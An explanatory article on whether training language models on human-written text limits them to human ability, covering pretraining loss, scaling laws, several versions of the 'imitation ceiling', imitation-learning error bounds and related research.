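# Does training on human-written text limit a language model to human ability?

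## How a language model learns from human text

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. It can write by choosing one continuation after another. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT acquire much of their ability by learning to predict text in very large collections, most of it written by people. Some people argue that such a model can at best match those writers. This claimed limit, the imitation ceiling, comes in several forms, and judging any of them requires some knowledge of what the training rewards.

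### Tokens and pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Many developers build their list of tokens with byte pair encoding, a data-compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to language. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It then repeats the counting and merging for a fixed number of rounds. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several.

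Two tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) reports that one recent model's training text comes to about 12.5 trillion tokens, but would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers used for comparison. Per-token figures from different models are therefore hard to compare, so researchers often convert them to figures per byte.

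Pretraining is the first and broadest training stage. The model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives the way similar documents tend to continue.

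The human text that a model learns from is a mixture that its developers choose. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes the mixture for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. DeepMind drew 45% of the training text from a large collection of web pages, 30% from books, 10% from news, 10% from a second web collection called C4, 4% from computer code and 1% from Wikipedia.

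The training task determines which outputs score better, but not how the model produces them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution, which shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, even though a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either.

### Cross-entropy loss

Pretraining scores a model by its cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average surprise at the actual next token. If the model gave that token probability q, its surprise is log₂(1/q) bits. The surprise is 0 when the probability is 1, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a probability of 1/4 gives 2 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats, where 2 bits is about 1.39 nats.

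The probabilities on the other tokens don't directly affect the score, but all the probabilities must sum to 1, so a model can raise one only by lowering others. Suppose that after the words "she poured herself a cup of", writers continue with "tea" half the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time and "water" a quarter of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.5 bits. A model that gives each drink one third does slightly worse, at 1.58 bits. A model that puts 98% on "tea", the most likely word, and 1% on each of the others does far worse, at about 3.34 bits, because half the time the writer uses one of the other words, and the loss is then 6.6 bits.

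The same holds for any set of tokens. Write p(y) for the true probability that token y comes next in a given context, and q(y) for the model's probability. The expected loss then splits into two sums:

Σ p(y) log 1/q(y) = Σ p(y) log 1/p(y) + Σ p(y) log p(y)/q(y)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is given what came before. It does not contain q, so changing the model cannot reduce it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. It is never negative, because ln t is at most t − 1, and substituting t = q(y)/p(y) and averaging under p shows that the negative of the divergence is at most zero. Since ln t equals t − 1 only at t = 1, the divergence is zero only when q(y) = p(y) for every token.

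In pretraining, a model's expected loss over all contexts is lowest when its probabilities match the distribution of human text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called the loss that remains at this minimum the irreducible loss and any loss above it the reducible loss. No real model matches the distribution exactly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that an exact match would require a prohibitive amount of training data.

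The irreducible loss is the part that no predictor could remove given the preceding text, so it depends on how much preceding text the predictor has. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate floor on the loss for each context length, and the floor falls as the context grows. This floor is also hard to measure, because researchers see only the total loss and have to infer how much of it is irreducible. Henighan and colleagues could not extract a meaningful value for natural language from the largest models of 2020. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.26 to 0.33, for web text collected in August 2026.

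A model can be calibrated and still have a loss far above the minimum. A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a 70% probability appear 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token is perfectly calibrated, though it has missed nearly everything there is to learn. Actual pretrained models are close to calibrated. When the same researchers corrected the probabilities of 45 public model versions, the loss fell by less than 0.34%. Most of the remaining reducible loss comes from information in the context that the model fails to use.

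Some of the shortfall is in plain facts. A person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so a model whose training text mentions it only once may not learn it well and will spread its probability over many dates. If the model then has to give a date, it will often give a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time, even if the text contains no errors.

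### The scaling law

Developers want to know in advance how far a larger training run will lower the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, because even a perfectly trained network of N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, since the model sees a finite sample of text and takes a finite number of steps. As N and D grow, both terms shrink toward zero and the loss approaches E.

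Cagnetta and colleagues offer an explanation of the data term. Words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated, and chance fluctuations in a small sample hide these correlations. With more text, the fluctuations shrink and the model can use words further back. They measured how fast correlations fade with distance in a body of text and how fast longer contexts reduce uncertainty, then used these two rates to predict how fast the loss falls with more data. The predictions matched experiments on short stories and Wikipedia articles, though the models were much smaller than commercial ones.

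The 2022 constants are now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. The original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published exponents made the fit worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the formula to models trained only on C4, with the two exponents forced to be equal.

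| Fit | E (nats per token) | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2085.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 521 | 1488 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With these values, the re-estimated formula gives a size term and a data term of about 0.08 nats each, and a total loss of 1.97. The original constants, before rounding, give a total of 1.92. The fits agree much better on the total loss than on the part that further scaling could remove, which is about 0.16 nats under the re-estimate and 0.23 under the original. Under either fit, scaling reduces the loss slowly. Under the re-estimate, halving the size term takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes nearly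 seven times as many tokens.

It is less clear how far the formula holds beyond the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones, which used up to 50 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The formula had described the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. However, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that a simpler formula, fitted to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of computer code. All of these formulas predict loss, which is an average over every token, and the same fall in loss can bring different gains on different tasks.

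### Temperature and post-training

A trained model outputs probabilities, and a separate rule turns them into text. The usual rule includes a setting called temperature, which changes what the model writes but not its parameters. In the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides, the model gives each token a score s, and the program picks a token with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the program samples from the learned probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. At T = 0.5, the probabilities of tea, coffee and water in the earlier example change from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Near zero, the program almost always picks "tea".

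Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of the answers that its developers want. In preference training, it learns to favour answers like those chosen by human judges or by a program that stands in for them. Developers combine such stages in various orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows one public model, OLMo 2, through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then a stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

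That last stage is an example of reinforcement learning from outcomes, which rewards a model for results that can be checked, such as a won game or a correct proof. The model makes many attempts, a checker marks each one, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The reward does not depend on whether an attempt resembles human writing, so the result about the minimum of the loss, which concerns matching human text, does not apply to this kind of training.

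### GPT-4 and the question of a limit

In March 2023, OpenAI published its report on GPT-4, which it had pretrained to predict the next token and then adjusted by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that lawyers in the United States must pass, compared with about the 10th for the earlier GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. It did much worse on a school exam in English literature, where it was between the 8th and 22nd percentile, and on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, where it was below the 5th.

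The bar exam result was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts a reanalysis by Martinez that compared GPT-4 with more representative groups. Its overall score was at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys, which is still close to the middle of the profession. On the written parts, it was at the 15th percentile of attorneys.

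OpenAI attributed the exam results mainly to pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average. Predicting human text had brought a model near human level on many tests, and people began to ask whether more of the same training could take a model beyond that level or whether progress would flatten there.

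## Five versions of the claim

People who argue that a model trained on human text cannot exceed its writers may mean different things. Some mean that the training objective limits the model, some that the content of the text does, and others that the way the model writes does. An experiment that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others. The answer also depends on what counts as exceeding the writers, because a model can be better than most of them and still worse than the best.

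### Four benchmarks for "exceed"

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, compared a model's error with four human benchmarks. He used questions with numerical answers and squared the distance between each answer and the truth, so that large mistakes count for much more than small ones. Write a for the true answer to a question, hᵢ for person i's answer, n for the number of people and E for the average over all the questions. The benchmarks are:

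- the average error of individuals: (1/n) Σ E[(a − hᵢ)²]
- the error of the averaged answer: E[(a − (1/n) Σ hᵢ)²]
- the error of the best individual overall: minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²]
- the error of the best individual on each question: E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²]

(Cunningham's post squares after taking the minimum in the last formula. That can't be what he meant, since it could select the answer furthest above the truth.)

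Three invented people and three questions are enough to tell the benchmarks apart.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 20 | 30 | 40 | |
| Ana | 18 | 32 | 42 | 4 |
| Ben | 27 | 29 | 45 | 25 |
| Chloe | 18 | 35 | 39 | 10 |
| Averaged answer | 21 | 32 | 42 | 3 |
| Closest person's answer | 18 | 29 | 39 | 2 |

The three individuals have an average error of 13, and Ana, the best of them, has an error of 4. Averaging their answers gives an error of 3, and taking the closest person's answer on each question gives 2. A model with an error of 3.5 would therefore beat each of its writers but lose to their averaged answer.

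Cunningham points out that the averaged answer can do better or worse than the best individual. He also argues that a model can reach the first three benchmarks by removing noise and combining expertise, but would need something more to beat the best individual on each question. Question 1 is a small exception, where the averaged answer of 21 is closer to the truth than anyone's own answer because some answers were too high and others too low.

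Whether a model exceeds human ability depends as much on the choice of questions as on the benchmark. In Cunningham's example, a model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. Across both subjects, it would beat every individual who isn't an expert in both, though its answers about water might never contain anything new to the hydrologist. Few people would deny that a model can have broader knowledge than any of the people who wrote its training text. The imitation ceiling is a more serious claim when it is about a single task, or when it compares the model with the best individual on each question.

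On some tasks, nobody could observe a model outperforming people, because human judgment defines the right answer. Cunningham's examples include interpreting a sentence and moderating online content. A model can look superhuman on such a task if its answers are more consistent than individuals' answers, or if the test compares it with amateurs but takes the correct answers from experts. Whether a photograph shows a dog doesn't depend on what people think they see, but most tests of image recognition still treat human labels as the truth. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of known objects, or blurring old ones, so that a model could be right where people are wrong.

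### The objective ceiling

The objective ceiling is the claim that a model that reached the minimum of the loss would have human skill and no more. Such a model would write what people write, including their mistakes, as often as they do. At temperature 1, its average score on a question would equal the average score of the people who wrote answers to that question, which can't be higher than the best of their scores.

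In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) present this reasoning as a natural expectation and then look for exceptions. They trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data, which they call transcendence. They also proved that sampling at a low temperature can enable transcendence.

Their result is consistent with the argument about a perfect copy, which is close to arithmetic, but it shows that the argument needs the model to match the text exactly, the program to sample at temperature 1, and the test questions to be like those in the text. Real models do not match the text exactly, and their users often choose lower temperatures. As a claim about real models, the objective ceiling is false if even one of them beats everyone who wrote its training text at the same task.

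It is also debatable whether learning from human text limits a model to human skill. People write down things they could not have worked out themselves, such as measurements or a chess program's moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued more generally that predicting a writer can take more intelligence than being that writer.

### The information ceiling

Another version of the claim is that the text itself sets the limit. If human writing leaves out what a learner would need to surpass people, a larger model can't make up for it, because no method of learning can recover what the data does not determine. For example, existing text does not determine the genome of a virus that has yet to evolve, so no model could learn it by reading. By contrast, the text already contains the axioms and rules of proof that determine whether an unproved theorem has a proof, even though nobody has found one.

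Cunningham's formal model gives one precise form of the information ceiling. A question is a list of features, each either +1 or −1, and the true answer is a weighted sum of those features. A person estimates the weights from the answers to some questions, but the estimate stays incomplete because there are far more weights than questions. The person then writes down questions and answers, and a computer that starts from the same assumptions estimates the weights from this record.

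If the person records everything, the computer ends up with exactly the same beliefs and mistakes. If the person records only part of it, the computer still matches the person on the recorded questions but can be expected to do worse on the others. These results assume a single person who makes no random errors and a computer that generalises no better than that person, so they don't establish a limit for models that learn from millions of people.

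Much human knowledge has probably never been written down. Even some people who expect text prediction to lead to intelligence far beyond the human level concede this. A lot of it is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it. For example, a baker may feel when dough is ready but leave no record that would let a reader do the same.

However, text can contain traces of tacit knowledge. A newspaper editor may be unable to explain what makes a good headline, but an archive may hold decades of the editor's choices. Cunningham argues that a model that accurately predicts human judgments must contain the tacit knowledge behind them. A developer could then use the model to search for the headline people would judge best, which the editor can't do by introspection. The information ceiling therefore depends less on whether people can explain a skill than on whether they recorded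 enough examples of its use.

In 2022, a writer known as janus proposed an opposing view, that what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe" that all the texts jointly imply, not by the most capable author. As janus explains, "conditional structure" refers to laws that describe what is expected to happen under what conditions. *LessWrong House Style*, a critique of the prose on the internet forum LessWrong, quotes the passage and complains, despite this explanation, that the phrase seems to mean no more than "structure".

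Suppose a thousand harbour masters each record the time of high water on a few days, and none of them understands the tides. Together, their records may reveal the rhythm of the tides much more precisely than any one of them could describe it. A model that predicted new entries well enough would have to use that rhythm.

The thesis is about what a model could learn in principle, and janus adds that the knowledge may not be easy to extract. The available text might also contain too little information for some of the predictions that general intelligence requires, as janus concedes. The same text may also fit several different worlds, and then even a perfect reader could not tell which is real. Both sides can therefore agree that text has a limit and disagree about where it lies. If a model that learned only from text reliably answered questions whose answers no writer knew, that would refute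 the claim that the limit is human knowledge, but it would not show that every question can be answered from text.

### The output ceiling

A model may have learned more than the people who wrote its training text knew, and still write as they would. When a school essay begins with a child's spelling mistakes, a good predictor will predict more of them, even if it can spell correctly. The output ceiling claim extends this to ability in general, holding that the model infers what kind of person is writing and continues at that person's level.

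A LessWrong post on whether human imitators are superhuman models under constraint described how this could happen. The author suggested that the simplest way to represent the writing of very many people might be a single idealised reasoner, better than any of them, plus a memorised list of the limits of particular groups and contexts, such as biases and gaps in knowledge. The author called the hypothesis speculative and based it on a loose analogy with a theory that large neural networks store a simple model of their data and a separate table of exceptions.

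One commenter replied that a modest form of it had to be true. A large model has memorised more of Wikipedia and learned more programming languages than any person has. Its answer to a single prompt may reflect only one kind of writer, but the rest of the knowledge is still in its parameters. The commenter thought it would take strong evidence to show that no prompt or further training could ever draw that knowledge out.

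The author answered that a weaker claim would be enough. Perhaps some prompt can draw out each piece of a model's knowledge, but no single prompt can draw out all of it. For instance, a model might produce certain knowledge only when the prompt sounds like it was written by an American gun rights activist. Such a model would hold more knowledge than any writer of its training text, but nobody could get it to apply all of that knowledge to one problem.

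Whether further training could remove this obstacle depends on how the model stores what it has learned. *What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, by the same author and Joar Skalse, compares several possibilities. The model might contain a separate routine for each kind of writer. Further training could then do little more than produce a slightly different human. It might instead have a general description of human minds in which each setting switches on some abilities and suppresses others, which would also make a superhuman system hard to reach. Or it might reason about what a given writer knows while drawing on a shared store of everything the writers knew. Reinforcement learning could then make the imagined writer someone rational who knows everything in that store. Skalse and his co-author spent less than an hour on the list and expected each entry to be wrong in detail.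 Still, the list shows that a model's ordinary output is poor evidence of what further training could bring out.

Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities give the commenter some support. Researchers trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough, and reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could only score the answers. But recovery may be unreliable without good demonstrations, and people can't demonstrate an ability they don't have.

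Cunningham gives a hypothetical example in which the wording of the prompt alone determines whether a model uses knowledge that no human has. Suppose a model has found a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer knows. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, it should answer as an astronomer would, using the accepted theory. If given the beginning of an observation report for June 16, it should predict what the observer saw, using the more accurate pattern it found. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

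A comment on Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raises the question of whether a model does its most useful thinking internally, in order to predict what a person would write, or in the predicted writing itself. The loss function alone can't answer this. To forecast an election, for instance, a model could weigh the evidence internally and output a result, or it could write out an analyst's reasoning step by step and take the analyst's conclusion. The output ceiling is a bigger obstacle if models depend on written reasoning, because that reasoning would tend to stay at the level of the people it resembles.

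### The soft ceiling

Someone can reject any fixed limit and still expect progress to slow near the writers' level. *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance* argues that prediction teaches skills such as mathematical reasoning only indirectly, to the extent that they help predict the next token. Neural networks learn easy things before hard ones, and much text can be predicted without exceptional ability.

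A rough calculation shows how small the reward could be. Suppose that an ability the writers lacked doubles the probability of the right token once in every 100,000 tokens. This saves one bit on that token, which lowers the average loss by about 0.000007 nats. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.16 nats under the re-estimated scaling law, more than 20,000 times as much. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, though, and an ability that helped with many kinds of text would lower the loss much more.

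The soft ceiling allows for superhuman results, so a single one can't refute it. Evidence against it would be a series of increasingly large pretraining runs in which ability on a task rose as fast above the level of the best writers as it had below it. Evidence for it would have to show a slowdown specific to the human level, because the scaling law already implies diminishing returns at every level.

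### The discovery ceiling

Text mostly records what people concluded and contains much less of the work that led them there, such as months of failed attempts and the gradual change in how a researcher saw the problem. Defenders of the discovery ceiling infer that a model can learn existing knowledge from text, but not how to find new things or keep learning. They add that a base model's parameters stay fixed after training, so whatever it works out in one conversation is lost in the next. David Silver, Richard Sutton and Steven Byrnes have made similar arguments.

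On this view, a model could still answer more questions correctly than any person, as long as the answers followed from known ideas. A substantial, verified discovery by a model that had learned only by predicting human text would count against the view. The same discovery would not count against it if the model had also been trained by reinforcement learning from outcomes, since the model could have learned what it needed from that training.

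### A model trained on weak chess players

Suppose a developer trains a model only on the games of weak chess players, then has it play the best of those players. Only the objective ceiling and the output ceiling would prevent it from winning regularly, and both depend on conditions the developer can change.

A perfect copy at temperature 1 would choose each move as often as the players did in the same position, including blunders, so the objective ceiling applies to it. Near temperature zero, the copy would almost always pick the most common move, which may well be better than the one a given player would have found. Zhang and colleagues attribute their model's success to low-temperature sampling.

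Under the output ceiling, the model might have learned more about chess than its play shows, but it would keep making weak moves because weak players' games continue that way. The developer could try to get better moves with a different prompt. If the game records included the players' ratings, for example, the prompt could specify a player rated higher than anyone in the data. The developer could also reward the model for winning, but the training would then no longer be imitation, as Cunningham notes of programs that learn by playing against themselves.

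The information ceiling is no obstacle here, because enough games reveal the rules, and the rules determine the best move in every position. The hard part is computing that move, since no computer could check all the possibilities. The soft ceiling also allows the model to win, but it gives a reason to expect little improvement beyond that, because knowing the best move helps only modestly in predicting players who often miss it.

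If the discovery ceiling holds, a model can still beat the players by making fewer of their mistakes. But it cannot find a strategy that none of them had thought of, or improve with practice after training ends.

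## Why a perfect copy cannot beat its best teacher

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of the objective ceiling before looking for exceptions to it. The proof takes only a few lines, but it depends on conditions that real text and ordinary use often don't meet. It also assumes a perfect copy, and a copy with small flaws can perform much worse than its teachers when it writes at length.

### The proof

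Suppose k experts answer the same kinds of question. An expert may answer the same question in different ways, so let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that expert i answers question x with y. Each time a question comes up, one expert, picked uniformly at random, answers it. The learner sees an unlimited number of these questions and answers, can represent any set of probabilities, and settles on the set with the lowest cross-entropy loss.

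A reward r(x, y) measures how good answer y is for question x. The score of an expert, or of the learner, is the average reward over the test questions and over the answers it might give:

S(f) = average over x of Σ f(y|x) r(x, y), summing over the answers y

Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that the learner's score cannot exceed the best expert's. The loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities match those in the data. Since a random expert gave each answer, the data contain the average of the experts' probabilities:

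f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

The score is linear in these probabilities, so the score of the average is the average of the scores:

S(f̂) = (1/k) Σ S(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ S(fᵢ)

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, and it equals that number only if all the experts score the same.

Suppose one writer is right 60% of the time, another is right 80% of the time, and each wrote half of the answers in the training data. A model that imitates this data exactly is right 70% of the time, which is better than the weaker writer but worse than the stronger one. The model doesn't combine what the two writers know. On a question that the stronger writer always gets right and the weaker one always gets wrong, it is right half the time, because it copies each writer equally often.

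### Where real text departs from the proof

Apart from a perfect fit to the data, the proof has four main premises:

- All the experts answer the same mix of questions.
- Each expert has the same weight in the data.
- The program samples answers at temperature 1.
- The test questions are like the training questions.

By the same algebra, the imitator cannot beat the stronger writer with unequal weights either, as long as the weights stay the same from question to question. If the stronger writer supplied three quarters of the answers, the imitator would be right 75% of the time, still short of that writer's 80%. Zhang and colleagues note that a learner might beat its experts without the assumption of uniform sampling, but this can only happen if the weights vary with the question.

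In real text, the weights vary with the subject, because hydrologists write more about water than entomologists do. The first premise is therefore false. The text before an answer also often shows who is writing, through a byline, the name of a journal or the standard of spelling.

Users often set the temperature below 1, and the last premise is false for most long prompts. In the formal setting, every possible question has some chance of appearing in training, so with unlimited data the learner sees each one answered many times, but most real prompts are new. Zhang and colleagues point out that even chess has so many possible games that the players in the data are very unlikely to have covered every position after about move 15. They add that their theory would have to drop this premise to deal with reasoning or with new combinations of known ideas.

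The proof also covers only the case where each answer is scored on its own. It doesn't apply when a user draws many answers and a program picks out a correct one, because the score is then no longer a simple average.

### Errors that build up

An imperfect copy has a further problem, because each of its actions affects the situation it faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this for programs that learn a task by watching an expert. Suppose the task has H steps, and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert encounters. After a mistake, the learner may be in a situation the expert never encountered, with no example to follow. If each step is worth one point, their result limits the expected loss to about εH², which grows with the square of the number of steps.

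*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, H. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers then loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. With a mistake rate ε of 0.1%, this learner loses about 5 steps out of 100 on average, and about 19 out of 200. A learner that recovered immediately would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid the squared growth in every case, even if it can consult the expert during training.

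Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, made a similar argument about text. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), e is the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still called them doomed at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

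The formula does imply a rapid decline. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, works out that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. But Miranda also lists three assumptions behind it, which are that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

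Recovering from errors makes a large difference. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step but, once off track, a 20% chance at each step of getting back on. As the text gets longer, its chance of being on track levels off at about 95%. Miranda proposes testing whether a formula that includes recovery fits real systems better than LeCun's, particularly systems in which a program checks each step of a proof, but reports no results.

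LeCun's e counts only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, so many ordinary mistakes don't count as errors. A model that writes a wrong line in a proof, for example, can still notice and correct it. The formula therefore shows a steep decline only if irreparable errors stay common as the text gets longer, which experiments would have to test. People also write one word after another and make mistakes, so even a steep decline would put a model below the people who wrote its training text only if it recovered less well than they do.

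### When length does not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the squared growth is not inevitable for learners trained with the same loss as language models. They considered an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Let M be the largest total reward for a whole sequence, n the number of sequences the learner has seen, and K the number of candidate policies (rules for acting) it chooses among. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner falls short of the expert by no more than

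8M · ln(2K/δ) / n

The length H does not appear in this bound. Ross and Bagnell started from the chance of a mistake at each step, so they had to allow for everything that might go wrong afterwards. Foster and colleagues instead bounded the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in the sequence. Until the first departure, the two have been through the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever is acting, and examples of the expert alone are enough to control it.

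The length can still affect the result through M and K. If every step has its own reward, M grows with H, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, but not to H squared. If the learner has separate parameters for each step, the number of candidates also grows with length. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use the same parameters at every position.

The bound also requires one of the candidates to match the expert exactly, a condition that real language models don't meet. When no candidate matches, the bound can depend on length again under some ways of measuring the mismatch.

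Human writers don't always continue a text in the same way. For experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee, in which halving the shortfall can take four times as many sequences. The number of sequences needed still doesn't depend on their length if the total reward is fixed, as when a long answer gets a single mark. If every step earns a reward, the number can grow with the square of the length.

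In their experiments, longer sequences did not significantly increase the shortfall for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but they did in a simple language task where the model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues say this happened because longer bracket sequences required a more complex expert. That is plausible, but a long proof or report is also usually harder to write than a short one, so the bracket task may be the better guide to real text.

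Errors can build up even faster in some physical tasks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does. This result doesn't directly apply to text, because tokens are discrete.

### A maximum reliability for each task

A working paper from June 2026 proposes a different limit, which would apply even to a perfect model. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for each task from the entropy of its answers. Write H(Y) for the uncertainty about the answer before one sees the prompt, and H(Y|X) for the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The ceiling is

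1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

The ceiling is the fraction of the uncertainty about the recorded answer that the prompt removes. A model sees only the prompt, so its output can't carry more information about the recorded answer than the prompt does. Majumdar concludes that no model's reliability can exceed the ceiling, whatever its size or design.

The proof of this bound is sound, but "reliability" here means information shared with the recorded answer, not skill. Suppose the only prompt asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, and writers choose 11, 13, 17 and 19 equally often. The prompt doesn't reveal which one a writer chose, so the ceiling is 0, yet a model that always answers 13 is always right. If instead every writer gives the same wrong answer to each question, the prompt determines the answer and the ceiling is 1, but a model that reproduces those answers is always wrong.

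Majumdar deals with the first problem by treating answers as equivalent if they serve the same purpose, such as two programs that pass the same tests. Majumdar then sets the ceiling at 1, or perfect performance, for formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, where better-than-human performance is relatively easy to recognise.

A model's accuracy is limited when the prompt leaves out information that the answer depends on. No model can be certain of a diagnosis from notes that fit two diseases. But a doctor who reads only those notes faces the same limit, which is therefore no reason to expect models to stop at human level.

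Majumdar compares the best scores on tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and writing as evidence for different ceilings. On most of the writing tests, the top five models score close together and well below the maximum. That is consistent with a ceiling, but current models may just have the same weaknesses, and a test score doesn't measure shared information.

The paper also claims that reliability falls at least exponentially with the length of the output, which would support LeCun, but the proof is faulty. It assumes that the error rate at each step is at most ε and concludes that the chance of completing L steps without an error is at most (1 − ε)^L. The assumption actually implies that this chance is at least (1 − ε)^L. For example, a model that made no errors would meet the assumption and always succeed. An earlier step, meant to show that errors make later errors more likely,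 applies a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, in the wrong direction.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

A 2023 experiment seemed to show the limits of imitation in practice. Several developers had tried to produce cheap rivals to ChatGPT by fine-tuning smaller models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using base models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters and between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had gained little or nothing on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy.

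One likely reason is that style appears in every answer, so a model can learn it from a few examples, while most facts appear in few or no answers. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation of this kind.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, and it tested something quite different from pretraining. The small models were trained to match a single, stronger teacher and copied it poorly, so the results don't show how a good copy of many writers would compare with the best of them. Even the largest set of imitation data was also less than one nine-thousandth the size of Chinchilla's training text.

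## Why predicting a writer can be harder than being one

A model that imitates human text perfectly can't score higher than the best answers it imitates, but learning to imitate them perfectly may take more ability than the writers had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made this argument on 8 April 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) He was answering people who think that a model that only has to write like humans has no use for abilities they lack. One commenter had heard skilled engineers at Google say that even enormous networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level.

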